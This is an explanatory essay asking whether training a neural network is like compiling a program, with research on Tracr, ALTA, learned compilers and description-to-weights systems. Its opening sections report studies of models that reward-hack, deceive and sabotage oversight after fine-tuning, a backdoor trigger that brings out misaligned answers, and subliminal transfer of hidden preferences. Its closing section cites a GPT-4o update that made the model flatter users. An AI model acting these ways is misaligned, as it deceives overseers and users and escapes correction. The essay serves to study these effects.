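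Two kinds of training that fit the same description can also have different results. Tan and colleagues report broad misalignment after fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on examples of reward hacking, in which an assistant exploits flaws in how people score its work. When OpenAI's researchers studied reward hacking on real coding tasks, they found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. The studies used different training and tests, so their results don't contradict each other, but they show that "the data contains reward hacking" is too vague to predict much from.

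Emergent misalignment can fairly be called a faulty source on coding questions, since the developers deliberately trained on bad answers. For a question about making money, though, the insecure code gives no correct answer, so training had nothing to translate, faithfully or unfaithfully. A defender could again compare this to undefined behaviour in C, where a write past the end of an array can corrupt data that an unrelated function uses. But the C standard rules out such writes in advance, whereas before Betley's experiment developers had no documented warning that insecure code could change a model's answers about money. The unusual musical tastes also suggest that developers can't avoid the problem just by removing harmful examples.

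### A preference hidden in numbers

In the cases so far, the training data contained something that could look suspicious, at least in hindsight. In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026, the data may contain nothing that a reader could notice.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct one copy of a language model, the teacher, to love cats and think about them all the time. They then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers, and keep only the answers that consist entirely of such numbers and separators. Next, they fine-tune another copy of the model, the student, on about 10,000 of these answers, without the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it may say "cat" much more often than before.

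Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the teacher and the student starting from the same weights. In the house example from earlier, suppose both start with weights of 1 for bedrooms and 1 for bathrooms, and fine-tuning then raises the teacher's bedroom weight to 2. The student trains only on the teacher's estimates for houses with as many bathrooms as bedrooms. The teacher estimates £300,000 for a house with one of each, so training raises both of the student's weights to 1.5. For the house with three bedrooms and one bathroom, which wasn't in the data, the student's estimate rises from £400,000 to £600,000, closer to the teacher's estimate of £700,000.

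Now suppose the student starts with weights of 3 and −1 instead. It gives the same estimates as before for the houses in the data, and training again adds 0.5 to each weight. But its estimate for the house with three bedrooms and one bathroom rises from £800,000 to £1,000,000, which is further from the teacher's, even though the same data moved the first student's estimate closer.

Cloud and colleagues showed mathematically that, under certain conditions, training a student on a teacher's outputs moves it towards the teacher if both started from the same weights. They also found no transfer between models with independent starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that the teacher's preference changes the numbers it generates in a way that depends on accidental details of its internal structure, so only a student with a similar structure will link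 those changes to the same preference. This would also explain why earlier researchers lost the effect when they shuffled the numbers or paraphrased the data.

However, more recent work shows that transfer doesn't strictly require matching starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) varied the starting weights and the order of the training data in Pythia, a family of small language models. A transfer counted as successful if the student gave the chosen animal a higher probability than every control student did. The control students had trained on numbers from a teacher with no special preference. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of runs succeeded, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among the successes. When the starting weights and the data order both differed, 19% succeeded and the median gain was 0.8 points,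 though the largest was 61.1.

That 19% amounted to 5,010 students, far more than the 586 or so that chance might have produced. Transfer also occurred between models of different sizes and designs. In OLMo, another model family, the gap was smaller. Changing both the starting weights and the training text reduced the success rate from 86% to 37% and the median gain from 9.6 to 2.5 points. Shared starting weights usually make transfer much stronger, but they are less essential than Cloud's original experiments suggested.

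Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of training with adapters, small sets of added weights that specialise a fixed network. They found that it was strongest for adapters of a certain size and disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. Without fine-tuning, a Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After fine-tuning on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, this rose to 50.4% with the system prompt used in training, but only to 12.9% with no system prompt. Tang and colleagues, however, found transfer after training all the weights of a Pythia model. They note that their strongest results between different Pythia models often required long training that made the students somewhat worse at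 ordinary language. Developers probably shouldn't take either the presence or absence of the effect for granted in any particular project.

A reader could find some traces of the preference in how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with independent random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. Students trained on these sequences still acquired 40–92% of the original preference in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo. An auditor who counted the numbers might therefore notice that some were unusually common, but couldn't tell from the counts alone that the student would come to prefer dogs. In OLMo, the auditor would also miss most of the signal.

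This is the hardest case for the claim that people govern a network through its data. The numbers contain no mistake, and the student learned to continue number sequences as the developers wanted. Any change in its favourite animal depends on both the numbers and its starting weights. Such a change resembles the second password that Thompson's compiler added to a clean login program. But the program's source rules out a second password, whereas a list of numbers is compatible with any favourite animal.

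### Editing the data like code

A defender of the analogy may regard all of these problems as bugs in the data. Programmers also write code with consequences they didn't foresee, and they fix it when they find out. The experiments support this to some extent. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the levels largely fixed the CoinRun network. OpenAI's researchers fully suppressed the misalignment in a model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning it on about 200 benign examples, which didn't have to involve code.

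However, these repairs fixed failures that people had already seen. A programmer who corrects the tax rate in an invoice program knows before recompiling what the program will charge. But someone whose model recommends a bank robbery may find nothing about banks in the fine-tuning data. In subliminal learning, the researchers had already filtered out everything except numbers and would have had no particular reason to delete any of the numbers.

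Inoculation prompting, the technique Tan and colleagues' paper is named after, is a more precise way to edit data. Developers give the training examples a short system prompt that asks for the behaviour they don't want. They then fine-tune the model as usual and leave the prompt out when people use the model. In a simple test, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without the added prompt, the model learned both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples, it answered other questions in English, still often in capitals.

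In another test, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without any added prompt, the model later answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the researchers added the sentence about Spanish to the Spanish examples only, the model reliably answered in French.

The paper also applies the method to emergent misalignment, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the examples of insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. In all three cases, the model gave far fewer malicious answers to unrelated questions but still learned the narrow behaviour in the examples, such as writing insecure code. The paper reports early signs that the method can also reduce subliminal learning.

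The result is easier to understand if the sentence works like a condition in a program. The original examples show an assistant that writes insecure code for no stated reason, whereas the edited ones show what it does when told to be evil. Someone who read the edited data literally might expect the opposite result, since every example now shows an evil assistant. Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the bad answers less surprising to the model, so its general behaviour needs to change less during training. They think the educational requests in Betley's second control may have worked the same way.

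The researchers then tested a new prediction of this explanation. They first trained a Qwen model to answer in Spanish when the system prompt called it Bob, and in capitals when it called it Alice. If an added prompt works by making a habit less surprising, then "You are Bob" should prevent the model from learning to answer in Spanish in general, even though the sentence doesn't mention Spanish. It did so about as well as the explicit instruction. "You are Alice" should have worked the same way for capitals, but its effect was much weaker.

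Predictions of this kind help the analogy because they suggest that developers can learn to foresee the effects of changing the data. So far, they can predict the direction of the effect better than its size, and much of the method still depends on trial and error. In the experiments with insecure code, prompts that mentioned malice almost completely prevented the misalignment, while those that only mentioned being evil worked somewhat less well. The paper concedes that the best prompts may be "non-obvious or unintuitive". The sentence about Spanish also made GPT-4.1, but not Qwen, learn capitals less well, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

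To test a defense against back doors, researchers trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code whose requests contained a special marker and 6,000 examples of secure code whose requests did not. The model then gave misaligned answers whenever the marker appeared. A prompt about being evil did little to prevent this unless it also mentioned an unusual marker in the request. The developers didn't need to know what the marker was or which examples contained it, but they had to suspect there was one.

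A correct compiler guarantees that an instruction inside an `if` statement runs only when the condition holds. Training made the added sentence act like such a condition, but without the guarantee. The models still gave rare misaligned answers without a special prompt, and a system prompt about writing code, which hadn't appeared in training, could bring the misalignment back.

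## Networks compiled from programs and compilers learned from examples

An added prompt only resembles an `if` statement, but researchers have built compilers that translate programs, including real `if` statements, into the weights of a neural network. Other researchers have trained networks to do a compiler's job. These experiments help settle whether trained networks lack a compiler's guarantee because they consist of weights or because of how developers obtain those weights.

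### A program and its layers

Most of this work uses transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer passes a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) through alternating attention and feed-forward layers. In an attention layer, each position takes in a weighted average of information from other positions, while a feed-forward layer processes each position on its own.

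*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces RASP, a small programming language whose operations match what transformer layers can do. `select` compares each position in the sequence with every other and marks the pairs that meet a condition, much as an attention layer determines which positions to use. `aggregate` then averages the values at the marked positions. Arithmetic and comparisons at a single position correspond to feed-forward layers. RASP has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input, because a standard transformer has a fixed number of layers.

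Two lines of code count how often each token occurs. `same = select(tokens, tokens, ==)` marks, for each token, every position that holds the same token, and `count = selector_width(same)` counts the marks. For the letters of "hello", the result is 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

Weiss and colleagues worked out how many layers such a program would need and then trained transformers to imitate it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler of the same name that produces the weights directly. The compiler first builds a graph of which operations depend on which. It then lists every value each variable could have, which is possible because the user fixes the vocabulary and maximum length in advance. In words of up to five letters, for example, a count can only be a whole number from 1 to 5. Next, it translates each operation separately, using a library of hand-designed components. It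 assigns these components to layers, reserves separate places for each variable in the list of numbers passed from layer to layer, and fills in the weight matrices.

Counting takes one attention layer and one feed-forward layer. Attention can only average, so Tracr uses a special marker at the start of every input. Each letter attends equally to the marker and to every copy of itself, and the layer averages a variable that is 1 at the marker and 0 elsewhere. A letter that occurs *c* times therefore gets 1/(*c* + 1). In "hello", the h gets 1/2 and each l gets 1/3. The feed-forward layer then turns 1/2 into 1, 1/3 into 2, and so on, up to 1/6 into 5.

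Tracr needs no examples of words paired with their counts. It includes the weights that turn 1/6 into 5 because the program requires them, even if nobody ever enters "lllll". Tracr preserves a program's semantics in much the same sense as CompCert does, though with weaker support. It has no machine-checked proof, it approximates some numerical functions, and a network compiled for words of up to five letters has no defined result for words of six.

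### The same design, compiled and trained

A compiled network and a trained one can have the same architecture, so they can be compared directly. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents a language with loops, along with a compiler that produces transformers in which the same layer runs repeatedly.

One of their tasks was parity, deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Their main program works from left to right. Each position starts with its own digit as its parity, and only the leftmost position starts as finished. In each round, the next position's parity becomes 1 if it differs from its finished neighbour's and 0 if it matches, and that position is then finished too. For the string 101, the second position becomes 1 in the first round and the third becomes 0 in the second round, so the number of 1s is even.

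The compiled networks were right on every test string of 21 to 40 digits. Shaw and colleagues also trained several transformers in the ordinary way on strings of up to 20 digits. A transformer that reuses its layers could in principle have learned the left-to-right program and applied it to longer strings, but all of the trained networks failed on strings with more 1s than they had seen in training. They were right on some longer strings with fewer 1s.

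The trained networks behaved as if they were running a different program, which adds up the 1s and then looks up whether the total is odd. The lookup needs a rule for every total. No string of 20 digits contains 21 ones, so deleting the rule for 21 would not change any answer on the training data. Shaw and colleagues proved that whenever part of a program is unnecessary for the training data in this way, some of the compiled network's weights can change without affecting its predictions on that data. A compiler includes the rule for 21 because it is in the source, but gradient descent can fit the examples without producing it.

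Much richer training data didn't always help. The researchers also trained the feed-forward layers on a record of every variable at every step of a program, and compiled the rest of the weights. With the left-to-right program, this worked at all test lengths if the program described a neighbour as "one to the left", but failed on strings longer than those in training if it used absolute positions, because position 21 never occurred in training.

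The parity results also complicate Furman's proposal that training searches for simple programs. After Shaw and colleagues removed everything the training data didn't require, the left-to-right program had 7 rules and the counting program had 31, yet networks trained in the ordinary way behaved like the counting program. Counting needs fewer layers, so training may favour shallow calculations over short lists of rules.

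Compiled ALTA networks also correctly added every tested pair of numbers with up to 50 digits. They solved all of SCAN, a set of tasks that involve turning commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, while trained transformers with as many as 512 layers did poorly on its harder test sets. Earlier researchers did, however, get transformers to learn parity by having them write out intermediate steps.

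### Compiling into larger networks

The survey *The New Compiler Stack* (2026) reports that these compilers still have significant limits on the size of programs they can handle and the variety of operations those programs can use. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) describes a modified version of ALTA's compiler that produces networks with fewer weights, for example by storing a yes-or-no variable as one number instead of two.

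Some recent projects add compiled layers to an existing language model. *LM²* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) describes an earlier project that compiled a 32-bit processor into extra layers of Qwen3.5-4B, so that C programs can run inside the model's weights. Chawla and Dhiman themselves took a small trained network that writes stories one character at a time and compiled it into a smaller version of Qwen.

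The main difficulty was arithmetic. Qwen's number format represents every whole number from −256 to 256 exactly, but not every larger one. Chawla and Dhiman therefore trained the story network so that each hidden unit adds up whole numbers within a limited range and switches on if the sum *z* reaches a threshold *θ*. The compiled layers calculate this as

relu(*z* − *θ* + 1) − relu(*z* − *θ*)

where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. With a threshold of 10, a sum of 9 gives 0 − 0 = 0, a sum of 10 gives 1 − 0 = 1, and a sum of 14 gives 5 − 4 = 1.

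In the tests, the combined model produced exactly the same characters as the story network run on its own in whole-number arithmetic. But the source of this translation was itself a trained network, so a perfect compiler would also have preserved any unwanted behavior the network had learned.

A language model can also act as the compiler. Researchers at MIT gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the code of the video game Breakout and asked it to write the weights of a network that plays the game, in one reply and without tools. Only 815 of that network's 20,486 weights were not zero. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, by a team at the Alan Turing Institute, repeated the experiment and then had Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 translate one of the new networks back into Python without running it. Both Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions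 tested. Both models also described the network as tracking the ball's direction, predicting the column where the ball will land, and moving the paddle there.

Astra is a less dependable compiler than Tracr, since its three attempts at Breakout scored 514, 550 and 307. But it has an advantage over training on examples, because it can read the rules. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) asked language models to write networks for unpublished games. On new levels, these networks did better than networks of the same design trained on the levels the language models saw. The paper attributes the difference to information in the source code that the levels don't contain.

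### Training a compiled network further

Once a compiler has produced weights, developers can train them like any others. Bunel, Desmaison and colleagues did this in *Adaptive Neural Compilation* (2016) to make programs faster. Their network controls a simple simulated computer, and its weights determine which instruction the computer executes at each step. A ten-line program becomes matrices with ten rows, one per line. Before training, the compiled networks solved their tasks exactly on any input.

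Gradient descent couldn't improve these exact weights because they made the correct instruction almost certain, which left the gradients close to zero. The researchers instead started from a blurred version, in which the correct instruction was only the most likely of several. Their loss penalised wrong results and every extra step the program took. For most tasks, they trained the network on inputs that all shared some regularity.

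One program finds the *k*th item of a linked list, in which each item stores the memory address of the next. The original program follows the links one at a time. In the training data, the items were always stored in order in adjacent memory locations, so a program could ignore the links and calculate the address. Gradient descent found this shortcut from 19 of 100 random seeds. The average number of steps fell from 18 to 11, and the number of steps no longer depended on *k*.

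The shortcut returns the wrong item if the list is scattered across memory. Some of the learned programs would also fail for values of *k* they had not adapted to. Bunel and colleagues counted a program as a success if it was faster than the original and correct on every test input that shared the training data's regularity, so neither failure counted. They acknowledged this, since they wanted programs suited to a particular kind of data.

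An optimising compiler may also take a shortcut, but only if the program's behaviour stays within what the source allows. Gradient descent sometimes found shortcuts that met this standard. One program added two numbers by repeatedly adding 1, and training replaced this loop with a method that takes the same number of steps for numbers of any size. But the loss doesn't distinguish a shortcut that works for all numbers from one that works only for lists in a certain order.

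In another task, the program had to add 1 to every number in an array. The trained network took 16 steps on average, compared with 34 for the best program the researchers could write for the same data. It saved steps by partly writing to several memory cells at once, which lowered its confidence in its answers from 1 to about 0.9.

Networks written by language models can lose performance much faster. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* reports that a single update with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, caused one such network to lose most of its success at its games.

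Lindner and colleagues constrained training more tightly when they used gradient descent to shrink networks from Tracr. They froze the compiled weights, trained only a matrix that compresses the values passing between layers into fewer dimensions, and penalised differences from the original network both inside the layers and in the output. Even this penalty applies only to the training inputs.

### Networks trained to do a compiler's job

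A network can also be trained to act as a compiler. Armengol-Estapé and O'Boyle (2021), in *Learning C to x86 Translation*, trained transformers on up to 500,000 C functions, each paired with the assembly code (a readable form of machine code) that GCC produced for it. Their best network correctly compiled 21 of 64 test functions.

It had the most trouble with functions that take many arguments or use pointers (variables that hold memory addresses). It often stopped before the end of the code, and it sometimes treated `true` and `false` as variable names. Their smallest network got none of the 64 test functions right. On a larger test set, 98.5% of its output was valid assembly code, but the code had no apparent connection to the C functions that the network was supposed to translate.

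When GCC miscompiles a function, its developers can look for the faulty line and correct it. A network that confuses `true` with a variable has no faulty line to correct, so its developers have to change the training, which may not fix the error.

Later systems are much more accurate, at least on small or simple programs. *LEGO-Compiler* (2025) correctly compiled more than 99% of a large collection of code by having a language model translate one block of a program at a time. According to the paper, translating a large program in one go doesn't scale. *Guaranteed Guess* (2025), in which "guaranteed" refers to tests, trained models to translate machine code for x86 processors, common in desktop computers, into code for ARM processors, common in phones. Its best model translated 99.39% of programs correctly from unoptimised x86 code, but only 45.12% from code compiled at optimisation level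 2.

General-purpose language models did less well. *Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler* (2025) tested four, all of which struggled with complex programs. Claude's valid assembly code usually behaved correctly, whereas the other models often wrote valid programs that behaved incorrectly. The paper concluded that relying on such models alone had no practical value at that stage. *QiMeng-NeuComBack* (2025) found that models trained to reason step by step, such as DeepSeek-R1, were substantially better than GPT-4o at translating a compiler's intermediate form into assembly code. It also had models test, repair and optimise their own output, and some of the resulting code ran at least as fast as a compiler's.

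The general-purpose models in these experiments are more than a year old, and current ones would probably do better. But even a perfect test score is only statistical evidence, and Armengol-Estapé and O'Boyle note that passing tests doesn't prove that two programs are equivalent. People could still rely on a learned compiler if a tool such as Alive2 proved each of its translations correct.

### Networks trained to imitate a program

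Developers sometimes train a network to stand in for a program they already have. Renda, Ding and Carbin (2021), in *Programming with Neural Surrogates of Programs*, call such a network a surrogate. They replaced a program that simulates a computer processor with a surrogate that ran 1.6 times as fast. In another experiment, retraining a surrogate on a different task reduced the simulator's error by up to 50%.

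Developers usually make a surrogate by running the program on many inputs and training a network on the results. In *Learning to Compile Programs to Neural Networks*, Weber, Michel and colleagues (2024) trained a network called CompNet to generate starting weights for the surrogate from the text of a C program. Developers then train the surrogate as before. With the same amount of data, surrogates that started from CompNet's weights had 1.9 to 9.5 times less error than surrogates that started from random weights.

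Weber and colleagues call this step compilation, but they measure the quality of a surrogate *f* of a program *p* by

E[*ℓ*(*f*(*x*), *p*(*x*))]

This is the average, over some distribution of inputs *x*, of a loss *ℓ* that measures how far the surrogate's output is from the program's. Leroy's definition of a correct compiler doesn't involve an average or a distribution. A surrogate can fail on rare inputs, and it can also be slightly wrong everywhere. One of the paper's diagrams shows a surrogate of sin(−2π*x*) that returns 0.52 for an input of 0.59, where the program would return about 0.54. An error like this would be a bug in a compiler, though it may not matter in photo processing.

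### Where the guarantee comes from

Surrogates are an especially clear test because their developers, unlike those of other networks, have human-written source code that defines the right output for every input. A surrogate still isn't guaranteed to match that code, because training uses it only to produce examples or suggest starting weights. The networks that Tracr and ALTA compile also consist of weights, but they follow their source code even on untested inputs.

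Avoiding gradient descent isn't enough either. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables* (2026), a language model reads a table of data and writes the weights of a network that predicts one of the columns. This uses no optimiser, but the table is still only a sample and doesn't determine the right prediction for a new row. The paper points out that a network has the same form wherever its weights came from.

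A compiler could in principle produce a network's billions of numbers from a readable program, so critics of AI can't infer that nobody controls a network just because nobody wrote its numbers by hand. But the scrambled chess engine showed that a defined procedure isn't enough for control. Control also requires a translation that preserves the source's meaning or a later proof that the result preserves it, and ordinary training provides neither. The story network inside Qwen shows that people also need a source they can check, since Chawla and Dhiman's translation was exact but preserved behaviour that nobody had specified.

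### Tasks that nobody can program

Critics could dismiss compiled networks as toys, because people train networks for tasks that nobody knows how to program, such as recognising faces or holding a conversation. Weiss and colleagues didn't expect any researcher to write a strong language model in RASP, and called such systems "not realizable in any programming language". This is too strong if taken literally, since Chawla and Dhiman mention a small language model that runs as a C program. But that program depends on trained weights, which nobody could have written from an understanding of English.

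The team at the Alan Turing Institute tested this limit by asking Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, without showing it any images. Astra's three networks got 50% right on average. A trained network with the same layers got 97%, and even a simple method that compares each image with the average image of each digit got 82%. Astra's networks looked for features such as strokes, bars and the insides of loops. They recognised most 0s and 1s but only about a fifth of the 9s. Describing a 9 as a loop with a tail below it is much easier than writing rules that recognise 9s in everyone's handwriting.

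People rarely need a neural network for a task that they can write a program to solve. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* reports that every model tested wrote better game-playing programs in Python than in weights, and it recommends writing a program whenever one can solve the task.

The objection is therefore right that compiled networks won't replace trained ones, but it doesn't support the compiler analogy. The analogy requires trained networks to have a source that covers new inputs, and according to the objection, nobody can write one for the tasks that make these networks useful.

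Compiled components could still be useful inside a trained network. A language model with a compiled adder could correctly add any two numbers up to a certain size, but it would still have to find the right two in, for example, a customer's email. Chawla and Dhiman's system also splits the work between trained and compiled parts. The original Qwen model classifies whether a message asks for a story by comparing its scores for "yes" and "no", and the compiled layers start generating text only if "yes" scores higher.

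## Turning written instructions into weights

Compilers such as Tracr need a formal program, and nobody can write a good one for tasks such as telling an urgent email from a routine one. Some recent systems produce weights from a description in plain English, and their developers call this compiling too. One clear advantage of a description over a dataset as a source is that an instruction such as "Return the identifiers of papers in PDF links and ignore all other links" applies to any text someone might enter, not only to the examples in a list. If a system preserved the meaning of such a description, its networks would have the kind of source the compiler analogy needs.

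### From a description to an adapter

*Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for "fuzzy functions", tasks that people find easy to describe but hard to reduce to rules, such as repairing a badly formatted data file or picking out the important lines of a log. For example, a program that looks for the word "today" can't tell an email about tonight's deadline from an advertisement for a sale that ends today.

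Suppose a developer enters "Classify if this is urgent". A language model with four billion weights restates the description in more detail and adds three to six examples of inputs and outputs. It is instructed to include every requirement, because the network that eventually does the task does not receive the original text.

A second model of the same size reads the description and the restatement and produces an adapter for the network that will do the task. This kind of adapter changes a weight matrix *W* to *W* + *BA*, where *A* and *B* are much thinner matrices. The system stores 64 ready-made versions of *A* and *B* for each type of weight matrix, and the second model decides how to mix them:

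*A* = *α*₁*A*₁ + *α*₂*A*₂ + … + *α*₆₄*A*₆₄

It mixes *B* in the same way, and it can use different mixtures for different layers. The text influences the adapter only through the coefficients *α*.

Finally, a fixed network with 0.6 billion weights, called the interpreter, loads the adapter, reads the restatement and an email, and outputs "urgent" or another label. Compiling a description takes 2.33 seconds on the researchers' server. Each adapter takes up about 23 MB, and one copy of the interpreter on a laptop can run any number of them.

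Zhang and colleagues trained only the second model and its ready-made matrices. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote the descriptions and, for each one, inputs with correct outputs, for a total of 10 million examples. Gradient descent then adjusted the second model so that the interpreter, with the adapter attached, became more likely to produce the correct outputs. This compiler is therefore a trained network itself, and its developers can only estimate from tests how well it translates descriptions outside its training data.

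An earlier system generates weights for small image classifiers from lists of descriptions such as "a photo of a cat". Tian, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Weight*, define how well the weights should match the text:

E[*M*(*f*, *c*)] ≥ *τ*

Here *M* measures how well a generated network *f* does the task described by *c*, for example by its accuracy. E is the average over the networks that the system might generate, and *τ* is a threshold that depends on the task. On new selections of 8 to 32 categories, the generated classifiers averaged 73.55% accuracy, compared with 64.03% for a baseline. With a threshold of 70%, this would count as success, even though the classifiers got more than a quarter of the images wrong.

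### How often the compiled networks are right

Zhang and colleagues tested their system on held-out descriptions from their own benchmark and on 1,618 descriptions that people had submitted to a public demonstration. GPT-5.4 wrote one input and one correct output for each user description. As baselines, the researchers gave the description and the input directly to Qwen3 models. The table shows how often each system's output exactly matched the reference.

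| System | Own benchmark | Users' descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights | 9.84% | 32.32% |
| Qwen3 with 4 billion weights | 49.63% | 46.60% |
| Qwen3 with 32 billion weights | 68.70% | 51.85% |
| Program-as-Weights, 0.6 billion weights | 73.78% | 50.68% |

The adapters clearly carry a lot of information about the task, since they let a very small network perform roughly as well as one about fifty times its size. They also outperformed ordinary fine-tuning of the whole small network on the same data, which reached 58.40%.

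However, the 73.78% score comes from favourable conditions. The same model wrote the training and test descriptions, and the researchers kept only test examples on which GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini agreed about the output. Without this filter, the score was 57.20%. The users' descriptions are a better guide to practice, though exact matching is too strict for some of them. When the researchers checked 100 outputs from these descriptions by hand, they judged 65% correct, compared with 48% that matched exactly.

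The researchers also had a language model write an ordinary Python program for each of 100 descriptions, with four test examples per description. For 33 descriptions, the Python program failed every example, while the compiled networks got 63.6% of them right. But for the 30 descriptions where Python got all four examples right, the networks got only 80.8% right. The method is useful when nobody can write a good program, but it introduces errors into tasks that a program would handle correctly.

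To test whether the restatement loses information, Zhang and colleagues asked two annotators to work out the outputs for 100 benchmark examples. For each example, one annotator saw the original description and the other saw only the restatement. Annotators matched the reference output on 92 examples when working from the original and on 88 when working from the restatement. Since a person could usually get the right answer from the restatement, most of the errors probably arise later, in the adapter and the interpreter.

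Restating a description can also add details to it. One description was for a program that splits a line of comma-separated data into fields, but it didn't specify the output format. The restatement specified a list of strings. C compilers make similar choices when the standard leaves the order of evaluation open, but programmers can look up in the standard which choices are left to the compiler. Here, the developer has to read the restatement to discover that there was a choice.

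The system tolerates mistakes in the description well. In one test, adding many typing errors lowered its score only from 66.92% to 66.21%. An ordinary compiler would stop at many such errors, which annoys programmers but also protects them. The pipeline that Zhang and colleagues describe has no step that rejects a description, so developers still receive a file that runs even when it doesn't do what they described.

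### Training an adapter on a teacher's examples

Deng, Nie and Shieber (2026), in *Compile by Training*, spend more time on each description. They start with the adapter from the fast compiler and then train it on examples written specifically for the task. Larger language models, called teachers, read the description and write inputs paired with the outputs that they think it requires. In the public version, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 together write 2,400 different pairs, and GPT-5.4-mini supplies about two thirds of them. Gradient descent then takes 100 steps to lower the loss

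−log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*₁) − log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*₂) − …

where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the interpreter, with the adapter attached, writes the output *y* for the input *x*. The interpreter still reads a restatement of the description with each input. But the loss compares its answers only with the teachers' answers, so if a teacher misunderstood the description, training rewards the misunderstanding.

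Deng and colleagues compared the two compilers on a subset of the benchmark where the fast compiler had produced no exact matches. GPT-5.5 graded each output as correct or incorrect, ignoring harmless differences in format. With the slower compiler, the share graded correct rose from 22.4% to 83.6%, while the time to compile a description rose from 3.5 to 50.9 seconds. The researchers chose this subset because the fast compiler did badly on it, so the improvement on ordinary descriptions would probably be smaller. GPT-5.5's grades matched the researchers' own on 97.7% of 128 outputs, which suggests they are roughly right. However, GPT-5.5 was also one of the teachers, so it might accept outputs that repeat its own misreadings.

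The choice of teacher made a large difference to accuracy. In tests on a separate set of descriptions, training on 3,600 examples from GPT-5.4-mini alone gave 74.6% correct. Replacing a third of them with examples from the stronger GPT-5.5 raised this to 85.1%. In another set of runs, five times as many examples raised the score only from 82.1% to 86.6%. What the finished program does depends on how well the teacher interprets English. In C, by contrast, a better compiler usually produces faster programs from the same source, but any correct compiler gives the results that the source defines.

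Deng and colleagues warn that the examples may inherit the teachers' errors. They advise anyone who needs guaranteed correctness to validate the outputs or keep ordinary code in control. In one of their demonstrations, a compiled network translates requests such as "jump twice, then dance" into a small formal language, and ordinary code in the browser checks the result before a 3D character performs it. The network produced the expected sequence of actions for 43 of 44 test requests. The check can reject a badly formed sequence, but it would accept a valid one with three jumps instead of two.

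### One description, followed through the pipeline

One example in the paper uses links to arXiv, an online archive of research papers. Links to an article's summary page contain /abs/ and links to its PDF contain /pdf/, each followed by the article's identifier. The description specifies a function that extracts the identifiers from /pdf/ links and ignores /abs/ links.

The developer's meaning can get lost before any model reads this text. Some links end in "v2" to indicate the second version of a paper, but the description doesn't specify whether "v2" is part of the identifier, or what to do when the same link occurs twice. If the developer needs these details and forgets to include them, the source is faulty, much like that of the programmer who used the wrong tax rate.

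A teacher then has to interpret the text. The teacher's instructions contain little more than the description and a request for a number of varied examples that follow it. One teacher might keep "v2" and the other might drop it, which would put both conventions in the training data. The system rejects answers in the wrong data format, but Deng and colleagues describe no step that compares the teachers' outputs with the description.

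Even if every example is correct, the sample may leave out a distinction that matters. In the paper's example, the input contains a /pdf/ link followed by an /abs/ link, and the output is the identifier from the /pdf/ link. "Return the first identifier" fits this example equally well. If the /pdf/ link came first in all 2,400 examples, both rules would fit the data, and gradient descent could produce either one. A varied sample would rule out this shortcut but could still omit papers from before 2007, whose identifiers have a different form.

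Finally, the adapter may not fit the examples exactly. Zhang and colleagues inspected a sample of outputs from the same small interpreter and found that it made mistakes about character positions and struggled to build structured data in several steps. A network could learn to choose the right link and still miscopy a digit of the identifier.

A programmer could handle this task with a short search pattern for /pdf/ followed by digits in the usual arrangement. The pattern would miss the older identifiers, but anyone who knew the notation could see this by reading it. Someone has to try the adapter to find out what it does with them. Zhang and colleagues compare the adapter's opacity to that of an ordinary binary, and note that people can inspect only the restatement. But people rarely need to read a binary because they trust the compiler to have preserved the source, and neither of these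 systems gives them a comparable reason to trust the adapter.

### The specification as source code

Developers of large language models also write long documents about how their models should behave. In *The New Code*, a talk to software engineers, Sean Grove (2025) argued that such a specification should be the lasting record of what people intend. Grove, who worked on alignment research at OpenAI, criticized programmers who use language models for keeping the generated code and throwing away the prompt that explains what they wanted. In a passage that *Forget Prompt Engineering* quotes, he compared this to a programmer who would "shred the source and then very carefully version control the binary".

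The talk's abstract, which Kim (2025) reposted in *The New Code*, claims that a specification "compiles to documentation, evaluations, model behaviors, and maybe even code". It compares specifications to the US Constitution, a written text with recorded amendments, and treats judicial review as the process that grades conduct against that text. According to Coconote's *Importance of Specifications in AI Development*, a transcript of the talk, Grove thought specifications might fulfill the industry's old dream of letting people write their intentions once and run them everywhere.

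Part of this argument holds up well. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic, so it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. As Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) note in *SpecEval*, this went against OpenAI's published specification, and OpenAI attributed it to the way it had weighted different feedback signals. The specification let people call the change an error without arguing about whether flattery is bad. A dataset of conversations wouldn't have settled whether it was an error, since some of the conversations might well have contained flattery that users liked.

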